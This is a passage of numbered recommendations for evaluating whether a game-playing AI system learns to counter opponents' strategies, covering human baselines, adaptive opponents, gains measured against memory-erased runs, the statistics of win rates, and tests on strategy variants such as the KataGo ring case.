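3. People should face the same strategies with the same records of earlier games, thinking time and rewards. Without them, a poor result may only mean that the task is hard. The Chess960 results also show how much the comparison matters, since the network dropped sharply against Stockfish but only slightly against the players on Lichess. There should be enough people to show how much they differ.

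4. In part of the test, human opponents should be free to respond. One good reply is enough against someone who keeps repeating a trick, but a person who sees that reply can change the trick or try another. This part should be separate from the games against fixed strategies, because when both sides are learning, the win rate may stay the same even though both have improved.

5. Researchers should measure the gain from the first games to the last and compare it with the same system's results when they erase its record after every game. A high average may only reflect skill that the system already had. They also need plenty of games. A player whose chance of winning is always 50% will win at least four more of its last 20 games than of its first 20 about 13% of the time, by luck alone.

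6. Once the system has learned to stop a strategy, opponents should switch to a variant that calls for the same idea. A system that has only memorised a reply may have to start again, as KataGo did when the rings changed. One that has learned why the reply works should need fewer games than it did the first time.
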